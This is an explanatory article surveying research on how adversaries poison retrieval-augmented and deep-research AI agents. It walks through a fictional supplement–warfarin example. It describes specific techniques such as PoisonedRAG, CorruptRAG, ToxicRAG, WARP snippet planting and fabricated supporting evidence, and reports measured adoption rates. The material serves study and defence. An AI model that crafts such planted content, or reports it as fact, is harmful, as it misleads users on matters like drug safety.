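# How adversaries manipulate AI agents that read and weigh documents

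## How an AI agent reads and weighs documents

Many AI systems now answer questions by finding documents, reading them and reporting what they seem to show. Such a system, here called a *reading agent*, combines a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) with a search tool. People use reading agents to compare products, check medical advice or survey a field of research without opening the sources themselves. Those sources come from the open web, review sites and sometimes other AI agents, and anyone who can write in those places can influence the answer without changing the model. Research on the problem is recent. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 security studies, 29 of which first appeared in 2025 or later.

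### From one search to hundreds

Agents that read documents differ mainly in how often they search and what they store along the way. The simplest design is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Software searches a collection once for the passages that best match the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model answers from those passages, and the system doesn't need to store notes.

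In a *search agent*, the model runs the search itself. It writes queries, looks at the results and decides whether to continue, using a growing record of its queries and their results. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes among quick lookups, "agentic search" and deep research.

A *deep-research agent* runs tens to hundreds of searches, by Luo and colleagues' count, and writes a long report with citations. It can't retain every page it reads, so it stores a digest. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this digest as a "research state" that holds the plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate write-ups. Each step (planning, searching, reading, analysing or synthesising) updates the state, and the agent writes its report from the final version. In Anthropic's Research system, a lead agent delegates to subagents that run in parallel. The lead agent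 saves its plan to memory at the start because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (word fragments), according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks a deep-research agent whether marrowleaf extract (a fictional supplement) is safe to take with warfarin, a common blood thinner. Suppose also that two hospital case reports link the combination to bleeding, and a laboratory study shows that marrowleaf slows the breakdown of warfarin. A company that sells marrowleaf wants the agent to say the combination is safe.

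**Forming queries.** The agent breaks the question into searches, perhaps one on interactions, one on side effects and one on dosage. The seller can't change the user's question or see the queries, but can influence later queries because they depend on what the agent has already read. If an early page praises a "Harlow score" for herbal safety, the agent may well look that score up, and the seller may have published the only pages about it. Luo and colleagues tried something similar with shopping questions. They planted a buying guide that introduced a made-up performance metric, and their agent searched for the metric in 72% of runs where ordinary pages were plentiful and 88% where they were scarce.

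**Retrieving.** A search engine returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets, and the agent must make a separate request to fetch each page (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*). The seller can publish new pages and hope that they rank, or add to pages that already rank by commenting on a forum thread or editing an encyclopedia entry. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions through three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and found that sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of the addresses retrieved. Among commercial products, such sites made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research.

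The agent opens some search results and skips others. Yu and colleagues list relying on snippets without opening the page as a typical error of search agents. Sometimes the snippet is all the agent can get. Reddit, for example, blocks the simple page requests that Zhang and colleagues' three systems make. A snippet runs to about 25 words, so a planted sentence of 13 words fills about half of it. On a full page, the same sentence is a smaller share of the text, and the software may cut it off. Co-STORM passes along only 1,000 words of source text per turn of its internal dialogue, while OmniThink picks the three chunks that best match each section of the report. Text near the top of a thread is more likely to be kept, which gives a seller a reason to buy upvotes for a planted comment.

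**Reading.** The chosen text enters the model's prompt, alongside the user's question and the developer's instructions. The agent then takes notes, for example "240-patient trial, no interaction with warfarin". If the note omits that the trial appears only on the seller's website, later steps cannot take that into account.

**Weighing.** The agent now has a note that reads "no interaction" and two case reports of bleeding. Luo and colleagues observe that most systems have no explicit rule for such conflicts and leave the model to judge authority, consistency and date implicitly. Yu and colleagues describe a characteristic failure in which the agent relies on whichever source it met early or found most prominent, without reconciling the conflict.

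*DRNOISE* (2026) measured how badly weighing can go. In each of its 100 tasks, two chains of ordinary records (ledgers, rosters, compliance logs) lead to the right answer, though no single record states it. The experimenters then added one unremarkable document that states a wrong answer outright. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96.3% correct to 26.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. Across the four models that did well without the false document, accuracy dropped by 66 to 88 percentage points. The search logs show that the agents had often retrieved truthful records and still gave the false answer. A short formula separates the two faults involved:

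d = (1 − r) · δ₀ + r · δ₁

Here d is the probability that the agent gives the false answer, and r is the probability that it finds a refutation before it stops searching. The probability of a false answer is δ₀ if the agent hasn't found a refutation and δ₁ if it has. An agent that stops too soon has a low r, and more searching would help it. An agent with a high δ₁ often fails to use the refutation it has found, so more searching may do little good.

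The test is hard because the agent always had to piece together the true answer but could read the false one directly. The marrowleaf case is easier because the hospital reports explicitly mention bleeding.

When the agent writes its report, it states a conclusion and attaches citations. The seller can't edit the report but may benefit from this format. Even a reader who follows a citation learns only that the report matches its source, not whether the source is true.

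### Three ways in

The seller can attack in three ways. It can publish *false content*, such as an account of a trial that never took place. This is a *content attack*, which misleads the agent through the document's claims and gives no instruction. The seller can also hide an *instruction* in a page, such as a line telling AI assistants to call marrowleaf safe. If the reading model obeys it, the attack is a *prompt injection*. Finally, the seller can supply *false assessments*, which add no claims about marrowleaf but are meant to influence how the agent judges other material. Examples include bought reviews and upvotes. A false verdict of "reliable source" from a subagent that vets pages for the lead agent would also count. Luo and colleagues identify delegation and shared memory among subagents as a boundary that needs defending, but the adversary did not control a subagent in any of their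 34 studies.

Security research long concentrated on attacks that use instructions. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argued that this left a gap. He classified attacks by whether they come directly from the user or indirectly through a retrieved document, and by whether they consist of instructions or data. Earlier work had covered direct instructions, direct data (persuasion) and indirect instructions. Indirect data, meaning a document that misinforms the agent without giving it instructions, had no name, so he called it an "attack by content".

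Schlichtkrull gives the example of a website that sells airline tickets for £100. One version of the page includes an instruction to disregard cheaper competitors, and the other includes a promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter that looks for commands can catch the instruction but not the promise. If the promise is true, an agent looking for cheap tickets should act on it. Whether it is an attack depends on whether the company pays the refund, which the agent can't determine from the wording. The same is true of the marrowleaf trial. If the trial had taken place, the seller's sentence would be just what the user needed, and a filter strict enough to delete it would also delete honest trial reports. Schlichtkrull concludes that an agent must look for evidence outside the document and ask who wrote it.

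He backed the argument with a small experiment. He gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios, each with one misleading document, and asked whether the document belonged in a summary for the user. Claude Sonnet 4 approved the fewest documents, 61.7%, while three models approved 98.3%. The setting was artificial because the models could not search for anything else, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The results also complicate the claim that a document's wording doesn't reveal whether it is misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 approved none of the documents in the ten healthcare scenarios, so a model's background knowledge can evidently help it reject some false content, at least where the claim sounds medically implausible.

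Luo and colleagues tested filtering directly with newer models, using Qwen3.8-Flash to screen every page for text that tries to command an AI. The filter caught all the pages that carried instructions and flagged no harmless ones. But it also flagged none of the pages that promoted a product through a made-up metric, and the agent made that product its top recommendation in 20% of runs with or without the filter.

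### What the adversary can and cannot do

A *threat model* specifies what the adversary in an experiment can do. In the usual threat model for reading agents, the adversary can publish pages but cannot change the language model, the search engine or the user's question. Of Luo and colleagues' 34 studies, 23 assumed an adversary who publishes their own pages. Only three considered edits to existing pages, and two let the adversary insert entries into the search results.

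Studies also differ in what they assume the adversary knows. Work on RAG often assumed that the adversary knew the exact question. One example is PoisonedRAG, an attack in which the planted text must first reach the model and then determine the model's answer. An adversary targeting a deep-research agent on the open web knows the topic at most.

Experimenters have good reason not to post false medical claims on the live web, so they simulate publication, and how they simulate it affects what their results mean. Zhang and colleagues intercept the search results and append their text to a target page only when the search engine has returned that page, so their experiment still includes the difficulty of being found. Their choice of targets favors the attacker, because they picked pages by watching the agents' own searches, which a real seller could only approximate with a search engine. Their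 placement of the text does the opposite, because they put it at the very end of each page, the worst position for an attacker. Zhu and colleagues place documents directly into the pool from which the agent retrieves, so they measure what happens once a *planted document* (one that an adversary publishes or edits for reading agents to use) has arrived, but not how often one would arrive.

### When an attack counts as a success

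Studies report an attack's success at four different points, and the figures are easy to confuse. *Retrieval*, or exposure, means that the planted text reached the agent. *Citation* means that the agent cited the page, and *mention* means that the agent's report names whatever the adversary is promoting. *Adoption* is the strictest measure, and Zhu and colleagues count it only when the report endorses the false claim as its own conclusion, not when it merely mentions, quotes or refutes the claim. The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which this happens.

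Three possible reports on marrowleaf show how the measures come apart. The agent retrieved the seller's page in every case.

| What the report says | Cites the seller's page | Mentions the false trial | Adopts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The seller describes a trial that found no interaction, but no registry lists it and two hospitals report bleeding. Avoid the combination." | Yes | Yes | No |
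| "A 240-patient trial found no interaction, so the combination is safe." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The combination is safe", with a citation to a general leaflet on warfarin | No | No | Yes |

The report in the top row did what it should, but a study that counted citations would record it as a successful attack. The attack in the bottom row is hard to detect by checking sources, because the planted page shaped the conclusion but isn't listed in the references.

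Zhang and colleagues' test on supplements, the closest real counterpart to the marrowleaf question, shows how the numbers shrink from one measure to the next. They put 460 questions adapted from online supplement forums to Co-STORM and planted text promoting a compound that doesn't exist. The text reached the agent in 99 runs (21.5%), the agent cited it in its knowledge base in 97 (21.1%), and the compound's name appeared in 46 final reports (10%). No report in their experiments mentioned a planted name without exposure, so the mention rate is a simple product:

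Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure) = 0.215 × 0.465 ≈ 0.10

Most of the protection came from the search engine, which usually didn't return the target page. When it did, nearly half of the reports named the compound. Software can count these reports, but the count would include any that warned readers against the compound, so Zhu and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to judge adoption.

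An agent can cite a document almost every time and still rarely adopt its claim. When Luo and colleagues planted three promotional pages that called an inferior product the best, their agent read them in every run and cited them in at least 99%, yet it made the product its top pick in none of the runs where ordinary pages were plentiful and in 6% where they were scarce. Most of the other pages contradicted the claim, and the models went with the majority. Zhu and colleagues found much less resistance. A single misleading document raised the average adoption rate from zero to 54.7%. By default, their documents were styled as research papers from prestigious institutions, and the false conclusions were often about methods or findings that don't exist, so an agent would probably find little to contradict them.

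## How a planted document is retrieved and believed

A page that says marrowleaf is safe with warfarin helps marrowleaf's seller only if the agent finds the page and accepts its claim. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) states these requirements as two conditions, which later work on attacks against RAG systems has largely kept. The *retrieval condition* is that the planted text must be among the passages the system retrieves for the question. The *generation condition* is that the text must lead the model to give the adversary's answer.

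### PoisonedRAG: a text in two parts

A RAG system usually picks passages by similarity. Its retriever turns the question Q and every text T in the collection into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares them:

score(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the programs that compute the embeddings, and Sim measures how close two embeddings are. The model receives the k texts with the highest scores, where k is often five. The score reflects what a text is about and doesn't depend on whether the text is true or who wrote it.

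The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated the question would score highly but give the model no answer to adopt. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text P from two pieces placed end to end, P = S ⊕ I. They write I so that a model given only I produces the false answer. They then choose S so that the whole text resembles the question and still produces that answer. An adversary who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself as S. To make a system name Tim Cook as head of OpenAI (their example), the adversary would open with the question and follow it with a passage that describes Cook in that job.

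When the adversary added five such texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, the system gave the adversary's answer to 97% of the target questions, which came from Natural Questions, a standard test set. The five other attacks that Zou and colleagues tried each succeeded on less than 70%. The size of the collection offered little protection because a planted text competes only with the few passages on its own topic. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. Unlike a marrowleaf seller, the adversary also knew the exact question and could write directly into the collection.

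### Attacks with a single document

Five planted texts can also outnumber the true passages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked 50 questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. They designed CorruptRAG, an attack for an adversary who can plant only one text per question. Since true passages will probably be retrieved with it, the planted text has to discredit them. It mentions the correct answer, calls the sources that give it outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest finding. The researchers chose this approach because language models tend to trust recent information. One variant uses a fixed template, while the other has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose, which is meant to affect answers to related questions too.

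*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further and added a false explanation of why the answer had changed. In one example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The planted document acknowledges that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts exposed a labelling error and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant. A marrowleaf page written this way would acknowledge the two bleeding cases, blame them on a contaminated batch, and claim that regulators had since withdrawn their warnings. An agent that then opened the hospital reports would already have a reason to discount them.

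Lu and colleagues compared five attacks, each limited to one document per question, on four small models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often the system adopted the false answer, from the least to the most susceptible model. The three right-hand columns are standard question sets.

| Attack | What the document does | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
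|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, cut to one text | Repeats the question and asserts the false answer | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | Calls the true answer outdated | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | Does the same in ordinary prose | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | Offers a chain of evidence and cites an authority | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | Tells how the answer changed and lists authorities | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

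For Natural Questions, this was almost purely a test of the generation condition. The collection held only 115–127 clean passages, and the experimenters added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. A planted document took the top rank for 90% of questions in the PoisonedRAG runs and 47% in the ToxicRAG runs, yet ToxicRAG succeeded about two to three times as often. (These counts include documents planted for other questions.)

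Retrieval mattered more on MS MARCO, which had 9,139 clean passages. ToxicRAG got no document into the top five for 34% of the questions, which could account for most of the 37–39% on which the attack failed. PoisonedRAG got a document into the top five for 88% of the questions but still failed on most of them.

Small differences in the table don't mean much. Each figure comes from one run on 100 questions, which may differ between attacks. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG scored 88% in the main comparison but 71% in a later test that lists the same settings. That 17-point gap is wider than its lead over the strongest rival, which ranged from 0 to 11 points. A larger difference looks more reliable. On all three question sets, the attacks written as fluent accounts beat both the bare assertion and the fixed template.

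### One document among 100,000

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested agents that search repeatedly, in a collection large enough that their searches could miss a planted document. The agents ran on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI, and answered 641 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard puzzles whose answers must fit several clues. Each planted document matched every clue and named a wrong answer.

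The experimenters first put the document directly into the search results. About 80% of the agents' answers then matched the false answer exactly, and it made little difference whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth. The agents also searched less and reported more confidence than they did without the document. Salesforce describes the agents as switching from looking for an answer to verifying one, but they often gave the false answer even when they had found nothing to support it.

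When the experimenters added the documents to a collection of over 100,000 clean ones, the larger model gave the false answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If it gave the false answer as often after receiving a planted document as it did in the forced test (80%), then it received one for roughly 29% of the questions (0.229 / 0.80).

The low starting accuracy suggests that the agent seldom had a true answer to weigh against the false one, so attacks might succeed less often on easier questions. Salesforce also tried three less specific documents per question, each supporting a single fact, to represent an adversary who doesn't know what users will ask. The success rate fell only to 18.5%. But the experimenters took those facts from the test questions, so this adversary still knew a good deal about what users would ask.

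### WARP: a few pages that keep coming back

In WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), an attacker adds text to existing pages that agents tend to retrieve for many questions on a topic. The attacker needs neither write access to the document collection nor the exact question. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

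The 176 questions form 11 clusters on subjects such as cancelling Xfinity internet service, brunch in Detroit, antivirus software and which cryptocurrency to buy. Zhang and colleagues wrote seed questions and had GPT-5.1 reword each one ten times. They then measured how often a page came back within a cluster. For an agent A and a cluster of questions Q, the *recurrence* of a page u is

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) · Σ_{q ∈ Q} 1[u ∈ R_A(q)]

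R_A(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q, and the term in the sum is 1 if u is among them and 0 otherwise. A thread retrieved for 6 of 11 brunch questions has a recurrence of 6/11, or about 0.55. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum, so the video's recurrence was 1.

In at least 10 of the 11 question clusters, each system retrieved the same user-editable page for two or more questions. STORM, which searches most widely, retrieved 163 such pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 of these pages in common, so one edit could reach users of both. The cluster on weight-loss supplements had almost none, probably because sites like those of health authorities dominate the results.

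Zhang and colleagues built each cluster from ten rewordings of one question, which probably raises these numbers because similar wordings will lead to similar searches. The more varied questions in their supplement test led to far less exposure.

#### What 13 words did

For each cluster, Zhang and colleagues invented a product or service and added about 13 words of praise to the search snippet of the editable page that the agent retrieved most often. One invention was Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin. In a sample report, Co-STORM listed it among real restaurants as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread. The results with one target page were as follows:

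| System | Text reached the agent | Report named the product, all runs | Report named the product, exposed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The product rule from the supplement test links the columns. Suppose the planted text reaches the agent in 60% of runs, and the report names the product in 45% of those. Then 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, so 27 out of 100 users who ask get a report that names the product. Someone who heard only "45%" would think that nearly half of users were affected. Readers of the WARP paper's abstract could make the same mistake, because it gives 38–51% as a share of the generated reports. The results section shows that this range covers only exposed runs, and that the range across all runs is 22–37%.

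An adversary can try to raise either factor. Using three pages instead of one raised STORM's exposure from 76% to 88% and its overall mention rate from 37% to 46%. But more exposure doesn't always raise the overall rate. When Zhang and colleagues targeted a whole subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit), OmniThink's exposure rose from 57% to 86%, but its mention rate in exposed runs fell from 38% to 23%, and its overall rate fell from 22% to 20%. OmniThink's selection of the best-matching chunks evidently dropped much of the planted text.

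The topic mattered too. In exposed runs, STORM's reports always named an invented roadside-assistance company and never an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is less likely to accept claims about unknown cryptocurrencies. Each of these figures comes from a small number of runs.

They also varied the length of the text in the Xfinity cluster. With about 8 words, Co-STORM cited the page in every exposed run but named the service in only 15%. The mention rate was 72% with 13 words and 100% with 21. In the main experiment, which used the same cluster and about 13 words, the rate was 41%, so wording or chance must also have a large effect.

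The snippet setting favours the adversary, but it is realistic. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that search-augmented models often retrieve relevant evidence but answer from the snippets without opening the pages. Zhang and colleagues also tried full Reddit threads, typically 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. The longer text weakened the attack but did not stop it. Mention rates in exposed runs were 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink, 9 to 12 points lower than with snippets on the same number of target pages.

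#### Blocking and filtering

The simplest defence is to ignore pages that anyone can edit. Zhang and colleagues blocked Co-STORM from using eight sites that host user content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This keeps out text planted on those sites, but Co-STORM did not search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. Prometheus-7B, a grading model, gave the reports 4.26 out of 5, down from 4.30 without the block. Zhang and colleagues argue that the true loss is greater because the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and barely reflect the absence of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question about brunch in Detroit, but many users asking about a drug interaction would surely accept the loss. Blocking these sites also does not stop sellers from planting text on their own websites.

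Filters fared worse. A common type measures *perplexity*, or how surprising a language model finds a text. This works against older attacks that contain garbled strings, but WARP's planted text is fluent. In a comparison of 300 planted and 300 ordinary snippets, the planted text was slightly less surprising than what real users write, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would tend to delete real users' comments instead of planted ones. Even with fluency treated as the warning sign, the best of three detectors had an AUROC of 0.675, meaning that it would rank a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random ordinary one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

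Zhang and colleagues estimated that having a language model screen only user-written pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and that screening every page would add 33–61%. They did not estimate how well the screening would work. There is some reason to doubt that it would work well, because Luo and colleagues' filter missed every page that merely promoted a product.

In the last test, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. They compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question, and found the two more alike than clean reports on different questions from the same cluster. This is an easy standard to meet, since an added sentence leaves most of a report unchanged. A defender also would not normally have a clean copy for comparison.

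#### Why the commercial systems were out of reach

None of these attack rates were measured on a commercial product. OpenAI and Google run their deep-research agents' searches on their own servers, where Zhang and colleagues could not insert text into the results. They considered it unethical to post false recommendations on the live web instead, so they could study only which pages these agents' finished reports cited.

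Gemini Deep Research cited 102 editable pages for more than one question in a cluster, including a video on cancelling Xfinity that it cited 19 times. An adversary would have obvious places to plant text, but the study doesn't show whether Gemini would repeat that text. OpenAI Deep Research rarely cited such pages, though it may have read some without citing them.

### What makes a passage convincing

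In both WARP and Salesforce's test, the agents often believed a planted document once it reached them. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which text models believe, using models now several generations old. They gave a model two paragraphs on a controversial question, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which side its answer took. Because the order of passages can sway a model, they ran both orders. They measured a paragraph's convincingness by its win rate, which is how often the model's answer took that paragraph's side.

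The models relied heavily on how relevant a text was to the question and largely ignored signs of credibility that matter to people, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. Wan, Wallace and Klein found little correlation between the paragraphs a model identified as convincing when asked directly and the paragraphs its answers actually followed.

If relevance also makes a document persuasive, an adversary can use the same feature to get it retrieved and believed. But relevance can't be the full explanation, because ToxicRAG's documents persuaded more often than PoisonedRAG's while ranking first less often. It is also unclear how much ToxicRAG's named authorities contributed. Varying their number from 5 to 25 made little difference, but Lu and colleagues did not report a version with none. Newer models may also respond more to credibility cues. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a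 benchmark of how models handle such cues, warns that misleading descriptions of a source could steer models' judgements.

A model's existing knowledge also affects whether it believes a planted document. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model as starting with a probability for each possible answer, which the evidence then shifts. The outcome depends on how much weight the prior answer keeps and how strongly the evidence favours a rival. This could help explain why an invented restaurant is easy to promote, since the model has no earlier belief about it. A strong prior doesn't always protect the model, though. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, an outdated answer from training sometimes overtook the correct retrieved one in the model's final layers.

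#### Evidence that is hard to falsify

A model may reject a false claim presented alone but accept it when it comes with the right supporting evidence. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Facade of Truth* with 4,800 false claims, which they made by distorting real news articles. GPT-4.1 drafted supporting evidence for each claim, such as expert statements, anecdotes and alleged leaks, then rewrote the drafts to remove conflicts with widely known facts. The finished evidence supported the claim indirectly and gave a model little to check against its own knowledge.

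The models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence and 1.72 with the first drafts, so crude evidence slightly lowered belief. The average was 3.57 after one round of revision and 3.91 after three. Across all models, the evidence raised belief scores by an average of 93.0% relative to their starting values, as when a score goes from 1.9 to about 3.7. A single revised piece raised GPT-5's score by 85.4%.

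More reasoning did not help Qwen-turbo, which gave false claims scores 23.1% higher with its reasoning mode on than with it off. Wan, Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they receive and favour a coherent story over stored facts. The evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations on 800 questions about what to do, such as whether to get vaccinated.

Health claims met more resistance, as in Schlichtkrull's experiment. GPT-5's average for the subtlest health claims was 3.21 after three rounds, against 4.08 for sports. The models saw evidence for only one side and could not search for more. Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, so a careful reader in the same position would probably also have come to believe the claims somewhat more. The test shows how far one-sided evidence can move a model, but not what an agent would do after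 finding a rebuttal.

Rebuttals to this kind of evidence can be expensive to find. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that having an AI agent verify misinformation that looked worth checking cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating it. Some fabricated articles cited real institutions and made claims that the agent couldn't settle without consulting experts or seeing non-public data. A marrowleaf page that quotes an unpublished hospital audit would fall into this group.

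Wan, Wu and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require checking the facts. A separate model reads the evidence first and adds a warning about its apparent intent, for example that it quotes selectively. These warnings lowered belief scores by 8.4–40.9%, depending on the models involved. GPT-5 also identified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting the claim, but this is weak support for the defence because honest evidence can support a claim too. The warnings help a reading agent only if they lower its trust in false evidence much more than in true evidence.

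### Generative engine optimisation

Businesses use much the same technique to sell real products. *Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means writing web content so that AI systems will retrieve, summarise or cite it, much as search engine optimisation (SEO) aims for a high rank in search results. Zhang and colleagues credit Aggarwal and colleagues with formalising GEO in 2024. Aggarwal and colleagues found that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in an AI-generated answer. This need not contradict Wan, Wallace and Klein, who measured which side of a dispute the answer took, because an AI system can cite a page without adopting its position.

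GEO research mostly studies fixed sets of top search results, so it assumes the retrieval condition is already met. Meeting that condition is hard enough to support a conventional SEO industry worth more than $80 billion a year. WARP avoids much of the problem by using a page that already ranks. It then applies GEO directly to meet the generation condition. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a promotional passage, rewrite it using GEO techniques, and shorten it to about 13 words for the snippet.

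Much of GEO is harmless or even useful. A company that has run a marrowleaf trial might put the result at the top of its page, state the number of patients and link to the registry, which would help an agent find the facts. But a company without a trial could copy that layout and present made-up numbers just as confidently. Marketers say that optimising for AI answers raises their clients' profits, though the evidence is anecdotal. Moderators of a supplement forum have already changed their practices because of posts aimed at AI systems.

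## How a false claim persists in research notes, memory and training

Once the marrowleaf seller's claim is in a deep-research agent's notes, it can shape the report long after the agent last saw the page. A false claim can last even longer if the agent saves it to a memory that carries over into other conversations, or if a developer trains a new model on text that repeats it.

### Early and late arrival

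Zhu and colleagues followed false claims through single research runs. Their tool, MisKnow-Agent, chooses one false conclusion for each of 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a standard test set, and has DeepSeek-V4 Pro write documents that support it. One task is to work out how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is unknown. The planted documents describe a nonexistent setting in the chemistry program Gaussian, claiming that it is new, solves the problem and is already used by 92% of research groups.

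The documents came in four styles (paper, news article, blog and social media post) and carried the names of made-up institutions with high, medium or low authority. After checks, 5,933 remained. The experimenters tried them on two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They added at most three documents per run and varied when they added them. The table gives the adoption rate, averaged over the three models.

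| When the documents arrived | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches, during research | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| In the last search before the final synthesis | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

A false claim that the agent retrieves early has to pass through more steps to reach the report. Later research may contradict it, or the agent may drop it while condensing its notes. The second is probably more common, since few web pages would contradict these invented findings. The difference between the frameworks fits this explanation. DeerFlow keeps retrieved documents in its observations and passes them to the component that writes the report, while WebThinker compresses them into a document memory and drafts section by section. But compression can also preserve a claim. In the WebThinker runs with DeepSeek-V4 Pro that Zhu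 and colleagues inspected, the agent recalled false evidence from early searches and reused it in the report.

The middle row isn't quite comparable with the others, because documents planted during research appeared only if they matched one of the agent's later queries, while the experimenters put the early and late documents directly into the results. Timing mattered much less in Salesforce's puzzle test, perhaps because those agents could stop searching as soon as they had an answer.

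Luo and colleagues, who describe an attack called Breadcrumbing, report that an agent's follow-up searches often dilute the influence of a single planted page. Attacks succeeded significantly more often when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every query and make the entries support each other. An attacker who can do that is much stronger than one who publishes a page and hopes the agent finds it.

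An agent can adopt false claims less often because it retrieves planted documents less often, rather than because it judges them better. With Intern-S1-Pro as the model, the WebThinker framework retrieved a planted document in 72% of runs and adopted its claim in 76.4% of those, for an overall rate of 0.72 × 0.764 ≈ 55%. DeerFlow retrieved one in 94% of runs and adopted the claim in 80.9% of those, or 76% overall. WebThinker's lower overall rate came mostly from retrieving the document less often. Intern-S1-Pro was also the only model for which the difference between the frameworks was statistically significant.

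### Rank, authority and style

A planted document's position in the search results hardly affected adoption, which averaged 66.2% when the planted documents came first, 65.5% when relevance set the order, and 64.5% when they came last. The comparison covers only documents that had already made the list, which was ten results long by default, so search rankings may still matter to a seller.

The apparent publisher and the writing style had larger effects. Zhu and colleagues also tested both on Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't alter its web search, so they left it running and supplied the documents through the interface for local sources.

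| Planted document | Open frameworks, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high-authority institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high-authority institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high-authority institution | 37.5% | 28% |

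These results suggest that current agents respond to signs of credibility, which the older models in Wan, Wallace and Klein's study largely ignored. But an adversary can fake both a paper's layout and an institution's name.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a paper-like style is a stronger cue than authority, but their results support this for the open frameworks and not for Gemini. In the open frameworks, the gap between papers and posts was 23.5 points and the gap between high and low authority was 14.8. In Gemini, the gaps were 26 points for style and 46 for authority. Style also varied with length and detail, since a post had room for only a few of the invented figures that a paper could present.

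### Why an agent adopts what it could have rejected

Five models with access to search, including the three that ran the open-source agents, had each already fact-checked these documents and classified all of them as false. MisKnow-Agent rewrote any document that a checker accepted and kept only those that all five rejected, so this result doesn't show that the models detect every false document. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how often the checkers would have rejected true documents. But the same models could evidently recognise these documents as false when that was their task.

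The difference in task probably explains much of the gap. A checker has to decide whether one document's central claim is true, so it searches for the Gaussian setting and finds no trace. The research agent has a question about catalysts, and the document seems to answer it. Once "Gaussian has a setting for this" is in its notes, the natural next step is to look up how to use the setting rather than check whether it exists. Just before the final synthesis, the agent has no more searches planned that might reveal that the setting doesn't exist.

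Telling the agents to verify important claims made them adopt false claims less often but didn't stop them entirely, so a missing instruction can't be the whole explanation. A model's explicit judgements may have limited influence on how it uses a text, as in Wan, Wallace and Klein's study of older models.

### How planted documents change the research plan

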